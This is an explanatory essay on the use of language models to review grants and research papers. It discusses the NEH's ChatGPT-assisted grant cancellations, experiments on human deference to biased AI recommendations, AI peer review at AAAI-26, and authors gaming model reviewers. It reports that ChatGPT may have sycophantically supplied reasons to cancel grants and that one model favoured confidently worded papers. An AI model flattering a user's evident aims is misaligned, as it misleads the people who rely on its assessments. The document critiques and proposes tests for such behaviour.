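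ChatGPT may also have made errors. Its explanation for the plastics project mentioned waste management and infrastructure codes but didn't mention diversity apart from the tag "#DEI", which looks like a mistake under any definition. But the lawyers, the judge and journalists picked such examples because they were striking, so the examples don't show how common mistakes were.

The staff had marked all of the grants in this group N/A, and ChatGPT flagged 91% of them. The staff were looking for the subjects named in the President's orders, while ChatGPT was looking for any relation to DEI, so the 91% isn't an error rate. To measure ChatGPT's error rate, people would have to assess a random sample of the same descriptions under one written definition.

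McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. Language models tend to agree with their users, but nobody tested whether that happened here. A simple test would be to ask ChatGPT whether the same descriptions "relate at all" to an unrelated subject, such as farming. If it also answered yes for most of them, the wording of the prompt would be a more likely cause than anything specific to DEI. Without such tests, the case is not evidence that ChatGPT has a learned bias for or against certain themes.

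The most serious fault was the lack of review. The NEH normally uses expert panels, staff recommendations and an advisory council before its chair approves a grant. For the cancellations, nobody compared ChatGPT's answers with the applications. McDonald read the rationales and noticed that some made no sense, but he had no power to act on this.

The process also allowed ChatGPT's answers to add grants to the list but not to remove any that the staff had flagged. Fox asked ChatGPT about the grants the staff had cleared, but he marked all the flagged ones as DEI without a similar check. Even a model whose errors were completely random would therefore have increased the number of cancellations.

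### Do people correct a biased recommendation?

Organisations often answer concerns about bias by saying that a person makes the final decision. This helps only if that person disagrees with the model's assessment in the right cases.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI*, a résumé-screening experiment in which 528 people chose applicants for 16 occupations. The researchers controlled the quality of the résumés and used names and memberships to indicate whether an applicant was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Some participants received recommendations from a simulated AI system, which let the researchers set how strongly it favoured one group.

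People chose applicants of different races at equal rates when they had no recommendations from the system or when its recommendations favoured no group. When the system favoured a group, people favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases. The recommendations influenced even some people who considered them poor or unimportant.

The experiment shows that a biased recommendation can create a preference that people didn't otherwise show. But it probably made disagreeing with the system unusually difficult. If two applicants are equally good, people have no strong reason to overrule the system and lose nothing by accepting its suggestion. The participants also didn't have to work with the people they chose. Professional recruiters might resist more, especially if one applicant were clearly better.

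Even experienced people don't always check carefully. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 résumés with help from AI systems of different quality. Recruiters with the better system spent less time on the résumés, accepted its recommendations more readily and were less accurate than those with the worse one. If a foundation improves its model, its staff could therefore check the model's assessments less carefully.

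The staff can reduce this influence by recording their own score before they see the model's. Doing this for every report would take as long as a full human assessment, but they could do it for a random sample and compare the scores.

Which verdicts people check also matters. Suppose the staff of the archive of 1,000 studies save time by rereading only the studies that the model passed, and they remove every undeserving one. They would keep 180 of the 500 studies of benefit (36%) and 160 of the 500 studies of harm (32%), although 40% of each deserve to pass. A false gap of 4 percentage points remains because the staff never see the deserving studies that the model failed.

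### One reviewer for a whole field

If only one foundation uses a biased model, an applicant can try another funder. This helps less if the other funders use the same model, or if one model reviews most of the work in a field.

The largest example so far is the AAAI-26 conference, which added a clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers (Biswas et al., *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). A multi-step system with access to tools produced all the AI reviews in less than a day. Surveyed authors and programme committee members rated them higher than the human reviews on several qualities, including technical accuracy and suggestions for improving the research.

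There is a good case for using a model this way, because submissions have grown faster than the supply of willing reviewers, and a tired reviewer may miss an error that a model would catch. Authors also get detailed advice quickly. The AI review was supplementary and labeled, so the people making the decision could give it less weight or ignore it.

A survey can't show whether the AI reviews biased the decisions. Every paper had an AI review, so there was no comparison group of similar papers without one. A conference could create such a group by withholding the AI reviews of some randomly chosen papers until the human reviewers had submitted their scores. If scores for certain themes or styles differed systematically between the two groups, the organisers would know that the AI reviews had influenced people and in which direction.

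The main concern about using one system so widely is that its biases don't cancel out. Human reviewers' biases differ, so a paper that annoys one reviewer may please the next. Suppose three conferences each have a 30% chance of rejecting a good paper. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three reject it is only 2.7% (0.3³). If all three follow the same model, and it consistently gives the paper low scores for its style, resubmitting won't help.

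*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that when several firms choose from the same applicants, a shared algorithm can lead to worse decisions overall, even if it is more accurate than the alternatives for each firm on its own. An organisation could therefore have good reason to adopt a model that leaves the field as a whole no better off.

A preference shared across many reviews could also change what people study. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini praised the novelty of a study's design less often than human reviewers did, and its empirical rigour more often. If reviews like these influenced every decision in a field for several years, unusual designs might become rarer. No one has yet shown that this is happening.

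Uniformity also has advantages. Applicants may consider it fairer to face the same standard than to depend on which reviewer they get. A bias in one widely used model is also easier to find and correct than the individual biases of thousands of reviewers, if somebody tests for it. Human reviewers in the same field often share tastes, so it is realistic to compare the model with a group of reviewers whose errors are already partly correlated.

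### When authors adapt to the model

Authors who know that a model will assess their work can ask a similar model to score a draft, then revise and rescore it until the score stops rising. Authors can also adapt without knowing anything about the model, by imitating the reports that received funding.

Some of these revisions improve the work. If the model's feedback leads the authors to add the missing number of schools that left the programme, the report deserves a higher score. In the simulation by Li and colleagues, revisions guided by a model's reviews brought nearly all the human-written papers above the pass mark. It is unclear how much the papers really improved, because the same model produced the reviews and the scores.

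Other revisions, such as polishing the prose or deleting hedges, can raise the score without changing the study. Trying many versions makes this more likely. A draft that scores well by luck will probably lose that advantage when the foundation runs its own assessment, because the noise will be different, but an advantage that comes from a stable bias will remain.

A ranking suffers most while only some authors have learned a style that raises their scores. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 point for merit and 0.5 for noise. The correlation between score and merit is then 0.89. If half the authors, regardless of merit, learn a style that adds 1 point, the correlation falls to 0.82. If all the authors learn it, the correlation returns to 0.89, but every score is now a point too high for the old pass mark. Those who adapt first may simply be the ones who can pay for the best models or for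 help with writing.

Adaptation can also make an informative cue useless. Once authors learn to include the word "preregistered" whether or not they followed a detailed plan, the word no longer separates good studies from poor ones. A model that relied on it becomes less accurate even though the model itself hasn't changed, so the foundation needs reference judgements on each new batch of reports.

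Hedges could lose their meaning in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed many more papers when they were worded confidently than when the same papers were hedged. If it decided which papers a conference accepted, authors would have a strong incentive to write "improves" where they now write "may improve". Readers would then find it harder to tell which results the authors doubted.
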